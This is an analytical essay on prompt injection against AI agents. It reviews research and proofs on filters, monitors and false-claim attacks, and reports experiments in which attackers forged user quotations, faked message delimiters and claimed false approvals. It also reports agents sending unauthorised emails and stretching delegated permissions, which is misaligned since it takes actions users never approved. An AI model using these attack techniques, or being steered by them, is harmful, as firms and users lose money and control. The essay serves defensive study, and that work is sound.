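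OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and deals with some customers who lie to get them. The employer gives the worker rules but expects a few lies to succeed, so its software limits the refunds that any customer can receive. OpenAI thinks an agent needs similar limits, since the most effective injections now look like ordinary deception. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that resembled a routine office email about a restructuring. It worked half of the time in tests with one particular user request. To catch such a message, a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without knowing the context.

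If the assistant is a confused deputy, the firm should find and remove any authority the assistant doesn't need, a job it can finish for a particular harm. If the assistant is more like an employee facing fraudsters, the work never ends. OpenAI, for example, trained another model to find new attacks on its browser agent, then retrained the agent against them. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Fixed limits make sense under either description, however, because a cap on refunds also restricts an employee's authority.

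Hardy's story and the scam comparison differ more about responsibility. Hardy's story suggests that whoever granted the authority is responsible, because the compiler's code was sound until Tymshare added the licence. By that reasoning, the firm is responsible for giving its assistant the whole ledger and a reply tool that can write to anyone. The scam comparison spreads responsibility more widely, and The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to it for that reason. It argues that the comparison shifts the burden to users, because people can learn to spot scams but only OpenAI can repair a technical flaw in its model.

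The objection is partly fair. OpenAI's December post does tell users to check confirmation requests carefully and limit the accounts the agent is logged in to. But a flaw in the model doesn't excuse a deployer that gave it needless access. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists restricted access, isolation and monitoring among the measures open to deployers. It seems reasonable to hold each party responsible for what it can change, and the firm can narrow the ledger account's permissions right away even though it can't retrain the model.

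The descriptions also set different standards for failure. One leaked invoice shows that a deputy has authority it shouldn't have, and the firm should fix that even if the leak never happens again. Companies instead judge fraud against staff by how often it happens, and accept some losses because preventing them all would cost too much.

That tolerance is harder to justify for a model. An employer can discipline a careless employee, which encourages the others to be careful, but discipline doesn't work that way on a model. A trick that fools one clerk also won't work on every other clerk. If a fraudulent email fools one clerk in a hundred, sending it to a thousand firms succeeds about ten times. But suppose an attacker buys access to a popular invoice assistant, refines a message in private until it works half of the time, and sends it to a thousand firms that use the same assistant. It could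 succeed about 500 times, and none of the firms would have seen the earlier failed attempts. The true number would probably be lower because firms give their assistants different instructions and tools, but a low failure rate in routine tests would still be poor evidence that the risk is small.

Copying also helps the defender, who can update every copy of a model faster than any company can retrain all its clerks. OpenAI had already given the retrained model to every user of the browser when it announced the change.

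### Cases that fit badly

An agent that only summarises has no tools for an attacker to misuse, but an attacker can still corrupt its output. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model that scores applications to approve it for interview. Capabilities don't help here, because the authority to invite the candidate belongs to the recruiter, who is acting on bad advice. Mellafe Zuvic notes that his check doesn't restrict text returned to a user either. MITRE's definition suggests a partial remedy, which is for the system to quote the passage behind each score. Without the quotation, the candidate's words reach the recruiter as if they were the system's own assessment. With it, the recruiter would have a chance to notice them.

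David C recommends a design rule, taken from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an agent should have no more authority than the person whose text it reads. By Rajani and colleagues' definition, such an agent can't be a confused deputy, because the attacker could have done the same thing without it. It can still suffer prompt injection. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as following instructions from an unauthorised source in a way that doesn't serve the user's task, whatever rights the source has. For example, if a supplier's email gets the assistant to send that supplier ten copies of its own invoice, the injection has succeeded but does little harm.

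The rule is harder to follow than it looks. Suppliers have no right to enter payments in the firm's bank queue, so an assistant that follows the rule can't prepare payments after reading supplier email. It can't send replies freely either, because they go out in the firm's name. If a supplier gets the assistant to confirm a price increase, the assistant has made a statement for the firm that the supplier had no right to make.

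Finally, the attacker may deceive the user first. Someone phones the clerk, claims to be a supplier's new bookkeeper and gives a new account number, and the clerk tells the assistant to pay it. The assistant has read nothing hostile and is doing what an authorised user asked. Hardy mentions a related problem, the Trojan horse, in which a user runs a hostile program that gets all of the user's authority. Capabilities limit the damage there because the user can give the program only the authority it needs. They don't help the clerk, who knowingly grants the authority the thief wants.

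The scam comparison fits this case exactly, and the remedy is the same one accounts departments used before they had AI agents. They called the supplier back on a number already on file. If the payment software won't release money to a new account until a second person has made that call, the rule also protects against a caller who persuades the clerk to paste a prepared text into the assistant.

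## Proofs that no model or filter can stop every injection

A phone call to a number on file protects the firm's payments however badly the assistant behaves. Two preprints from 2026 claim to prove that the firm can't instead rely on an assistant that nobody can mislead, or on a filter that removes every attack before the assistant reads it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that no model of the usual design can guarantee complete prevention. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) argues much the same about filters that rewrite prompts. Neither paper seems to have gone through peer review or drawn a published rebuttal so far, so this section goes through the proofs step by step.

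### The case against the model

Pant and colleagues are concerned with a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, authorise a tool call or write to memory. These decisions may depend on what an outside message means, but not on how its author happened to encode it. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, *u* and *u′* two outside messages, and C the probabilities of the various control decisions. The requirement is:

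if *u* ≡ *u′*, then C(*s*, *u*) = C(*s*, *u′*)

Here ≡ means the two messages have the same meaning for the task. A model violates the requirement if it refuses a request in plain English but grants the same request when it is followed by a string of gibberish.

The proof starts with the origin of a piece of text. Suppose someone sees only the numbers that represent the text inside the model and has to guess whether its source was trusted. If both sources are equally common, the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

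P = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Under the formula, which is a standard result in statistics, a distance of 0.9 would mean an error rate of 5 per cent. The formula also implies that nobody can recover the origin perfectly if the two distributions overlap at all.

The overlap is easy to prove for single tokens, because the word "send" has the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, but nobody expects to identify an author from one word. Deeper in the model, a token's representation also reflects its position and the markers around it, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of proving it. They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using 300 texts from system prompts and 300 from user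 messages. A statistical distance between the two groups rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at the eighth layer, then fell to 0.76 at the last. But this distance can be small for groups that are close together without overlapping, so the measurements don't prove the assumption.

Ye and colleagues provide better evidence that models confuse the origins of text. They put identical neutral text inside each of five role markers and trained a classifier to recover the marker from the model's internal state. When they applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening, style outweighed the markers. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning with the correct markers, 83 per cent with no markers, and 85 per cent when the markers attributed everything to the user. But the classifier could learn the markers only because they leave a trace in the internal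 state, so these results don't show that no method could recover the origin.

Next, Pant and colleagues show that outside text enters the calculation behind every control decision. A language model repeatedly updates the representation at each position by adding up contributions *v* from other positions, each with a weight α:

update = Σ<sub>trusted</sub> α*v* + Σ<sub>untrusted</sub> α*v*

The position that produces the next token draws on both the developer's instructions and the supplier's email, so the untrusted sum is always there. This step is sound, and almost true by definition, since a model that gave the email no weight couldn't answer it. But it shows only that the email influences the output, not that it controls it, just as a clerk can read a fraudulent letter and still throw it away.

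The final part of the proof concerns training. Anyone can rephrase, translate or re-encode a message in endless ways, and training covers only finitely many of them, so correct decisions on the training examples don't guarantee correct decisions on the rest. This argument is correct, and it applies equally to any finite set of tests.

The main theorem then goes too far. Pant and colleagues move from "the model's decision on an unseen version isn't guaranteed to match" to "it fails to match", but an unchecked answer can still be right. Programmers can know that a sorting routine works on every list without trying every list, because they can reason about its code, and nothing in the proof rules out a similar analysis of a model's weights. Even a model that had learned to refuse every request, though useless, would be a counterexample, because its decisions would never depend on the encoding.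 Two of the paper's assumptions would exclude such a model, but the main theorem is supposed to hold without them.

More seriously, the requirement doesn't describe prompt injection well. The hostile message to the invoice assistant asked for another supplier's invoices in ordinary words. It means something different from a routine payment query, so the requirement allows the assistant to treat it differently. An assistant that obeyed this request in every wording and every language would satisfy the requirement and still leak the invoices every time. An assistant that rejected a few harmless emails because of odd formatting would violate the requirement, though no attacker would gain anything. Even a flawless proof about this property therefore wouldn't settle whether a model can resist every injection.

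The practical evidence is mixed too. Pant and colleagues cite published attacks in which strings of gibberish made several models comply with requests they had refused, which does violate the requirement. In their own experiment, two small models refused all five kinds of injection. The answers changed in length and framing, but the researchers accept that this isn't a violation under their strict definition.

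### The case against a rewriting filter

Bhatt and colleagues study a wrapper, a function D that takes each prompt *x* and passes a possibly rewritten prompt D(*x*) to the model. A score *f*(*x*) measures how dangerous the model's response to *x* is, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They would like the wrapper to have three properties:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
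- **Utility preservation:** D(*x*) = *x* for every safe prompt.
- **Completeness:** *f*(D(*x*)) < τ for every prompt, safe or not.

They prove that no wrapper can have all three properties if the score is continuous, the prompts include both safe and unsafe ones, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning it is all in one piece.

To see why, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper has to leave safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Since a tiny change in the prompt can't cause a jump in the rewrite, it has to leave 0.5 unchanged too, but completeness requires a score below 0.5. The general proof has the same structure. By continuity, the set of unchanged prompts includes its own edge. That set contains every safe prompt, so it also contains the edge of the safe region. This edge lies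 outside the safe region, so at least one unchanged prompt scores exactly at the threshold.

The wrapper in this example can still make every prompt safe except 0.5 itself. Suppose it replaces every prompt *x* above 0.5 with 1 − *x*, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4. This wrapper is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign, for instance a polite refusal. They also show that the theorem still holds if the wrapper may reword safe prompts but must keep their scores the same. If it may change those scores by up to ε, some threshold prompt still ends up with a score of at least τ − ε.

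Their next result concerns prompts near the one that gets through, which they call *z*. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the wrapper stretches the distance between two prompts by at most a factor of K. Then

*f*(D(*x*)) ≥ τ − L K · distance(*x*, *z*)

In the example, L and K are both 1, so the wrapper can't lower a value of 0.6 below 0.4. It lowers it to exactly 0.4. The bound limits the safety margin near the threshold, but it doesn't mean nearby prompts remain unsafe.

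The strongest result does identify prompts that remain unsafe. Because *z* stays where it is and the wrapper can stretch distances only so much, it can move a prompt *x* by at most (K + 1) times its distance from *z*. Let ℓ be the fastest rate at which the wrapper's own moves change the score. If

*f*(*x*) > τ + ℓ (K + 1) · distance(*x*, *z*)

then the wrapper can't bring *x* down to the threshold. Any prompts that meet this condition fill a whole region, so they aren't just an isolated point. But there may not be any. In the example the score would have to rise by more than 2 per unit of distance, and it rises by 1. The theorem therefore catches wrappers that reduce danger too slowly for the terrain, and a wrapper that moves prompts in a better direction can escape it.

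To test this, Bhatt and colleagues scored prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, on a grid of how indirectly each prompt asked for something harmful and how much it invoked authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated wrappers as moves across the grid. One smooth wrapper moved prompts almost parallel to the lines of equal danger, and all three cells that the theorem identified stayed unsafe. This is weak support, since a wrapper that moves in that direction can hardly reduce the danger. The wrapper also moved the safe cells, although the theorem is about wrappers that leave them unchanged. Wrappers that could jump up to five grid steps left three cells unsafe, and those that could jump eight left none. Jumps break the theorem's assumption of continuity, so these results don't contradict the theorem, but they show how much it depends on that assumption.

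Bhatt and colleagues verified their deductions with Lean, a proof-checking program. That makes a logical error unlikely, but Lean can't check whether real prompts and filters meet their assumptions.

### Real prompts and real filters

No email lies halfway between two emails that differ by one letter. A model can also read only a limited number of tokens, so its possible prompts form a finite set, which isn't connected in the sense the theorem needs. In reply, Bhatt and colleagues show that any finite set of observed scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, and that the theorem holds for every such extension. But the prompt that gets through may then lie between real prompts, where there is no text for an attacker to send.

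Their other reply is a proof, for finite sets, that if a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe, at least two different prompts must get the same rewrite. If *u* is an unsafe prompt, its rewrite D(*u*) is safe, so the wrapper leaves D(*u*) unchanged, and both *u* and D(*u*) end up as D(*u*). The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that such a wrapper is impossible. A wrapper that replaced every hostile email with one fixed harmless email would meet both conditions. It would destroy the text of the attack, but the paper itself describes that loss as how such a defence works. The theorem doesn't address the hard part in practice, which is working out which emails are hostile.

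A filter can also refuse a prompt instead of rewriting it. In the one-dimensional example, a wrapper that sends everything from 0.5 upwards to 0 is complete and leaves safe prompts unchanged, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. Refusal is discontinuous in the same way. The project's page *Limitations & Counter-examples* lists refusals, blocklists, filters on the model's output, human review and changes to the model as outside the theorem.

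Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give a separate proof that does cover refusal. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long calculation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle. The model has time to solve it and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't detect that a request is there. Ball and colleagues construct a model and a set of attack prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones, assuming that secure time-lock puzzles exist. They admit that the model may be contrived. The proof shows that no fast filter works for every conceivable model, but leaves open whether some filter could work for the model behind a given invoice assistant.

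Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for output filters when it is hard to tell whether an answer is harmful. When it is easy, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that if a judge recognises every bad output, software can replace each one with a fixed safe reply, so that no bad output is released whatever the prompt. *AgentSecBench* (2026) has a comparable result for exact strings, in which software removes a string from the input before the model reads it and rejects any output that contains it. The firm could use this to keep a particular account number out of its replies, but an exact match would miss the same number written out in words. No simple rule can recognise every misleading reply.

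Pant and colleagues exclude from their theorem architectures that keep instructions and data in separate channels, and systems in which software outside the model authorises the tool calls. They name ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of outside text, as an early example of the separation they want. But ASIDE models still followed some injected instructions, so falling outside the theorem doesn't make a model safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem and adds "if attainable". *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which outside text can't gain authority, by construction. The design doesn't guarantee that the model's answer won't carry out an injected instruction. That can only be measured, and in tests the share of injections it withstood rose from 27 to 94 per cent.

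### Not perfect and not useful

Under their assumptions, the two papers show that nobody can use training examples to certify a model's behaviour on every possible wording, and that no continuous wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged can bring every response strictly below the threshold. But they don't prove that every model is vulnerable to some injection, and they don't limit what software outside the model can enforce. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues for a different limit, based on claims an agent can't verify, but also says that defences aren't futile.

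Neither paper's main theorem gives the number of prompts that get through. The wrapper in the one-dimensional example lets through only the prompt at the threshold, but the main theorem classes it as incomplete just as it would a wrapper that does nothing and lets every attack through. Bhatt and colleagues calculate a minimum size for the band of prompts just below the threshold and, in one dimension, for the set that stays unsafe when the score rises steeply enough. But these are volumes in an abstract space of prompts, so they don't show how often real attacks would succeed. Attackers search for weak spots rather than sending prompts at random, so even a small number of failures is reassuring only if those failures are hard to find.

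Whether an imperfect filter is worth having depends on the job and on the cost of each kind of mistake. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) gives the example of a product review that tells the reader to ignore all the other reviews. A translation system should translate that sentence faithfully, while a summarising system shouldn't let it decide the summary. For a given task, let *p* be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack. In the simplest version of the calculation, removing the passage is cheaper on average when

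*p* > C<sub>block</sub> / (C<sub>block</sub> + C<sub>attack</sub>)

where C<sub>block</sub> is the cost of removing a genuine passage and C<sub>attack</sub> the cost of a successful attack. Suppose a wrongly blocked email costs the firm £5 of a clerk's time and a leak costs £5,000. The firm should then block any email with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being hostile. A filter that catches most attacks could easily pay for itself on these figures, even though it would offer no guarantee.

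### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the model

A positive result has also appeared. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers agents that settle their plan of tool calls from the user's request before they read anything untrusted. Trusted software carries out the plan, and a monitor allows or blocks every call. Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside text. The real agent is relatively secure if

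leaks(real agent) ⊆ leaks(imaginary agent)

A leak is a pair of possible secrets that the attacker can tell apart using what he receives. So if an injection lets him tell two secrets apart, he must also have been able to do so by sending some ordinary message.

The main theorem is that the agent is relatively secure if, as soon as it first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. This holds whichever instructions the model obeys. Dongol verified the proof with Isabelle/HOL, another proof-checking program. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the times at which the model obeys don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Relative security is also a fairly lenient standard. Suppose an agent's ordinary task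 is to tell a stranger whether his guess at a secret is correct. If an injection made it send him the whole secret, the agent would still count as relatively secure, because for any two secrets there is a guess that would have told them apart without the injection.

The theorem doesn't cover the invoice assistant, because its model chooses each tool call as it goes. If the firm rebuilt it around a fixed plan, the monitor would withdraw the reply tool at the first email, and the assistant couldn't answer any supplier. Dongol points out that a monitor that blocks every call is relatively secure too, so someone has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

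The follow-up paper *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison from leaks to unwanted actions. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. The imaginary agent makes one payment, using the amount and payee on the invoice. If an injection gets the real agent to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, the agent fails the test, because no invoice could make the imaginary agent pay twice. If the injection only changes the payee from Bob to Mallory, the agent passes, because an ordinary invoice naming Mallory would have led to the same payment.

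## False claims that contain no instruction

The invoice in Dongol's example falsely states that the user owes Mallory. It contains no instruction for a filter to find or a model to refuse, so even a model that never obeyed outside text could act on the false claim.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian argue that attacks will increasingly use false claims that contain no instruction, and that separating instructions from data won't stop them. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The request itself isn't suspicious, since people who want refunds have to ask for them. But the claim of approval may be false, and labelling the email as outside text doesn't show whether it is. A system that let nothing in the email influence it would be safe from false approvals, but it would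 also ignore real ones.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether someone may pass on information depends on the norms of the setting as well as on the information itself. A patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist but not to her employer. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes these norms with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may pass, such as the patient's consent.

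Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to actions. Suppose a supplier emails the firm's shared mailbox to say it has changed banks, and gives a new account number for future payments. The table shows what the assistant would need to know before acting on the email, and where the firm could find evidence.

| Parameter | What the assistant needs to know | Evidence outside the email's text |
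|---|---|---|
| Sender | Did the supplier write this, or someone using its name? | Authentication of the sending domain, though a thief in the supplier's own mailbox would pass |
| Recipient | Who owns the new account? | The bank's record of the account holder |
| Subject | Whose money is at stake? | The ledger, which shows what the firm owes this supplier |
| Type of information | Does the change affect one invoice or every future payment? | The payment software's settings |
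| Transmission principle | Who may change these details, and has that person agreed? | The firm's payment rules and a call to the number on file |

An attacker can put a false answer to any of these questions in the email, one that would make the payment appropriate if true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that older attacks fit the same description. Text that imitates a system message gives a false sender, and a demand to ignore earlier instructions claims an authority that its writer doesn't have. An agent with all five answers right still has to judge whether the action serves the user's interests. A sender can influence that judgement too, for example by warning that an important client will leave unless somebody confirms a meeting.

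*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines false claims about who sent a message and similar facts. A mail tool uses punctuation marks to separate the sender's address from the body when it returns messages to a model. The researchers imitated this structure in the body of an email, and the model mistook part of a stranger's email for a separate message from someone else. The models often accepted rough imitations that a database would reject, even after software had neutralised the special characters. Against some of the best agent defences, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7 per cent of attempts, while planted data succeeded in up to 50 per cent.

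This is good independent evidence that a defence can stop instructions and still miss false data. A false sender address is also easier to fix than a false claim that a department head gave approval in person. The mail server already has the address each message came from, so the firm's payment software can take it from there instead of from the model, but no server records an informal approval given in person.

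### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that an agent can't avoid both kinds of mistake if a genuine request and a fraudulent one look identical to it. Call the situation in which the supplier really has changed banks *w*⁺, and the situation in which a thief wrote the email *w*⁻. Let O(*w*) be everything the agent can observe, including the email, the earlier correspondence and the results of any checks. The proof assumes that

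O(*w*⁺) = O(*w*⁻)

The agent may respond partly at random, but the probabilities can depend only on what it observes. It therefore enters the new account with the same probability, *q*, in both situations. The attack succeeds with probability *q*, and the agent blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *q*, so

P(attack succeeds) + P(genuine request blocked) = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

Training can change *q*, but these two probabilities will still add up to 1, so at least one of them must be a half or more. If the agent accepts nine such emails in ten, it pays the thief with probability 0.9 and turns away the honest supplier with probability 0.1. If it always responds to the same input in the same way, it either always pays the thief or always turns away the honest supplier.

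A compromise between the two extremes doesn't help either. If the firm weights each kind of mistake by its frequency and cost, the expected loss is linear in *q*, so it is lowest when the agent acts on every such email or on none.

The proof is correct, but its practical importance depends on how often such pairs occur. The paper's abstract suggests that an adversary can always create a context in which a forbidden action appears legitimate, but the appendix states that the theorem "does not prove that such a pair exists in every deployment". Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. If a trusted check correctly reveals whether the action is appropriate, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply to them. A corollary covers a choice among several sets of checks, but it assumes that each set leaves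 at least one pair indistinguishable.

"Blocked" also covers a wide range of outcomes. If an agent holds a request and asks the clerk, the proof counts the request as blocked because the agent has not acted on it, but an honest supplier may be delayed by only an afternoon. For changes of bank details, the firm can set *q* to 0 and give the decision to a person who can check by phone, if it is willing to pay for the calls.

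### Emails that differ by one clause

To see how agents handle such claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian simulated an email assistant with a tool for sending replies. A language model wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails for it, and the emails in each pair differed by only one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One version states that company policy has already authorised the user's assistant to send acknowledgements, and the other says only that an automated reply would be fine.

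The researchers first ran all 8,400 emails through Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two injection detectors from Meta. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen email with a claim of authority higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5.

This result is narrow because the detectors search for attempts to override a model, and the instructions for writing the dataset banned that kind of wording. A detector trained on claims of permission could probably learn to spot them, since only one version in each pair contains such a claim. But it could not determine from the email whether the claim was true. OpenAI also reports that filters between an agent and the outside world usually miss its most developed examples of these attacks.

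The researchers then paired each email with two user requests. One asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. The other authorised replies. They compared an ordinary Llama model with Meta SecAlign, the version that Chen and colleagues had trained to ignore requests in outside data. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model sent an email.

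| Model | Summary only: neutral / claimed authority | Replies authorised: neutral / claimed authority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 49.8 / 54.0 | 97.3 / 97.7 |
| Meta SecAlign (70B) | 85.1 / 88.2 | 99.7 / 99.8 |

The protected model sent unauthorised emails far more often than the unprotected one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have covered only recognisable patterns of injection, or may have assumed that outside text never justifies an action, which is wrong for an assistant that is sometimes allowed to act on such text. They didn't test either explanation, and comparing two related models doesn't show that such training generally has this effect.

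The false claim made little difference, raising the rate of unauthorised sending by about four percentage points for one model and three for the other. Both models failed mostly by replying to emails when the user had asked only for a summary. The assistant had standing instructions to send emails directly whenever appropriate, without asking the user first, which may have encouraged this.

Both models did better on 4,300 injections that people had written for a public hacking challenge, and neither sent any emails. However, the user had also asked for a warning about suspicious content, and Meta SecAlign flagged only 54.6 per cent of the injections, against 89.8 per cent for the ordinary model. The training seems to have made Meta SecAlign worse at reporting attacks, even those it resisted.

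### An attacker who keeps trying

A real attacker can revise an email that doesn't work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, write attacks against an assistant running on the same model. They picked 150 scenarios in which the user hadn't authorised any reply. The attacker could read the assistant's standing instructions, and after each failure a third model explained what had gone wrong. The attacker had three separate runs at each scenario, with up to 15 emails per run.

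The attacker succeeded in 145 of the 150 scenarios (96.7 per cent), compared with 0.67 per cent for the original emails from the dataset. The attacker had up to 45 attempts at each scenario, but its first email succeeded in 61.4 per cent of cases, so repeated attempts explain only part of the increase.

The best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models. Compared with the original emails, they raised the success rate from 8.0 to 63.3 per cent on GPT-5.4, from 32.7 to 89.3 per cent on GPT-5.2, and from 49.7 to 92.6 per cent on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

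Most often, the attacker invented an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email thread. In one scenario, a training coordinator wrote that a colleague had authorized the assistant to confirm staff attendance. The assistant flagged this as an unverified claim and sent nothing. When the attacker put a similar permission in a forged message from the user, the assistant eventually sent the confirmation and reminded her that she had arranged for such replies.

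This is a serious failure, but a check could tell the fabricated quotation from a real one. The user's mail server records what she sent, so software could search it for the quoted message, find nothing, and withhold the permission. The experiment shows how readily an agent accepts a quotation when it has no way to look up the original.

In a variant, the attacker could use persuasion but not invent permissions. For example, it could write that every other department had already confirmed. The attack worked in 79.0 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5.2 but rarely against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't put much weight on the figure, because the attacking model often invented permissions anyway. In one run that kept to the rule, a user asked for a summary of messages about conferences, and the assistant confirmed that the user would moderate a panel.

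### Permission that spreads

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody lies. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague forwards an email from an outsider and asks the assistant to do two things. The user has delegated the first, such as updating the status of a legal file. The second is to send the outsider a message that the user hasn't approved, such as telling a law firm that the company accepts a contract clause. Models sometimes treated permission for the first task as permission for the second. GPT-5.2 emailed the outsider in 65 per cent of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent.

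The researchers then added a sentence from the user saying that messages to outsiders needed her approval. The rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2. Such a sentence is easy to add, so the firm should give one to its invoice assistant. But the model still has to interpret it, and this test did not include an attacker trying to get around it. A mail server that held messages to outsiders until the clerk approved them would enforce the same rule without relying on the model.

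A record of past requests helped less consistently. In 300 simulated conversations, a user let a colleague make one kind of request, and the colleague later asked for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with the later request in 29.9 per cent of cases when it had seen only the permission, and in 7.0 per cent when it had also seen a series of permitted requests. The rate fell less for GPT-5.4, from 36.2 to 24.5 per cent, and for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2 to 24.2 per cent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker could exploit the agent's reliance on history by shaping the early exchanges. For example, a dishonest supplier might send months of routine queries before giving new bank details.

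Language models generated both these conversations and the two-request scenarios, and people checked them. Because the text is generated, researchers can change one detail at a time, which real mail rarely allows, but the percentages don't predict how often an assistant would fail with a real company's mailbox. The researchers also decided in advance which action was appropriate in each case, whereas real colleagues often disagree. In one conversation, a colleague who is allowed to create tasks and update their status asks the assistant to mark a task as high priority. The test counts it as a failure if the assistant does so, though many managers wouldn't mind.

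### Checking the claim

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend that the model reason about the context while other software verifies claims against reliable records. Possible checks include verifying a sender's identity cryptographically, comparing claims with outside records and asking the user. They caution that each check covers only some claims, and an attacker can keep inventing new ones.

That is a real difficulty for a general assistant, but less of one for an assistant with four tools. The firm only has to verify the facts on which each dangerous action depends, not every story a supplier might tell. Under the call-back rule for new accounts, the software requires the same confirmation whether the email's explanation is a merger, an audit or a closed branch.

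The check also has to use records that the attacker can't edit. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, includes a case in which an agent checks invoices against purchase orders and a supplier list and reports signs of fraud. The attack adds a note to the agent's reference files that explains mismatched account numbers as leftovers from a bank migration, so that the agent will drop genuine warnings from its report. A few lines of ordinary code that compared the account numbers would report the mismatch regardless of the note.

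Some claims can't be checked against any record. A supplier may write that the clerk agreed to a higher price on the phone last week. Only the clerk can confirm that, so the assistant has to ask. If the clerk has left the company, the firm faces the trade-off in the proof, as it would if a person did the assistant's job.

### Fraud or prompt injection?

A thief who emails false bank details is committing fraud, and the same email might fool a human clerk, so it is fair to question whether this is prompt injection. The instructions for generating the paired emails in the experiments support this objection. They describe the permitted techniques as "social engineering, NOT prompt injection" and require that the techniques could fool a careful human reader.

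Published definitions don't settle whether false claims count as prompt injection. OpenAI classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, but defines it as a third party misleading the model with malicious instructions. A false account number doesn't easily fit that definition. Choi and colleagues count both planted instructions and planted data as indirect prompt injection. If the term covers any text that makes a model depart from what its operator or user wants, it also covers false claims that have this effect.

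The experiments include several kinds of failure. Forged bank details could fool a clerk, so "fraud" describes them well. A forged quotation from the user might fool a new human assistant, but not the user. Few human assistants would reply to the mail when asked for a summary, and this mistake can happen without a fraudster.

The choice of definition changes what the proof establishes. The proof doesn't refer to language models and would apply equally to a clerk or a machine that tossed a coin. If prompt injection includes every false claim, nobody can eliminate it where claims can't be verified. That limit isn't specific to AI agents, because it also applies to fraud against people. The proof leaves open whether better models could eliminate prompt injection if the term covers only planted instructions. The claim in the paper's title therefore depends on the broad definition.

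The definition also affects how much a model developer's assurance covers. The developer might truthfully state that its model never follows planted instructions, and the firm could still pay a thief. Tests can have the same gap. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which measures fraud against agents that spend money, used garak, a program that scans language models for known weaknesses, for comparison. Garak detected a jailbreak but gave no warning about payment evasion, which it wasn't designed to find. According to *Agentic Commerce Bench*, earlier security benchmarks of this kind measure whether someone manipulated the agent, but not whether anyone improperly gained money. The firm should therefore include false invoices and false bank details in its own tests, whether or not it calls them prompt injection.

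## How often attacks succeed against current defences

To test the invoice assistant, the firm needs a set of planted instructions and false invoices, and the easiest choice is a published collection. The firm runs every attack in the collection and reports the attack success rate, which here means the share of attempts that work. This rate can be close to zero even if a determined attacker would get past the defence nearly every time.

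### The trouble with a fixed list

If none of 500 known attack emails works on the assistant, an attacker can still write a new one that might. The company that sold the defence has probably seen the same collection and adjusted its product until those attacks failed. An email that fooled a model in 2023 may also fail today because the model has changed, regardless of the defence.

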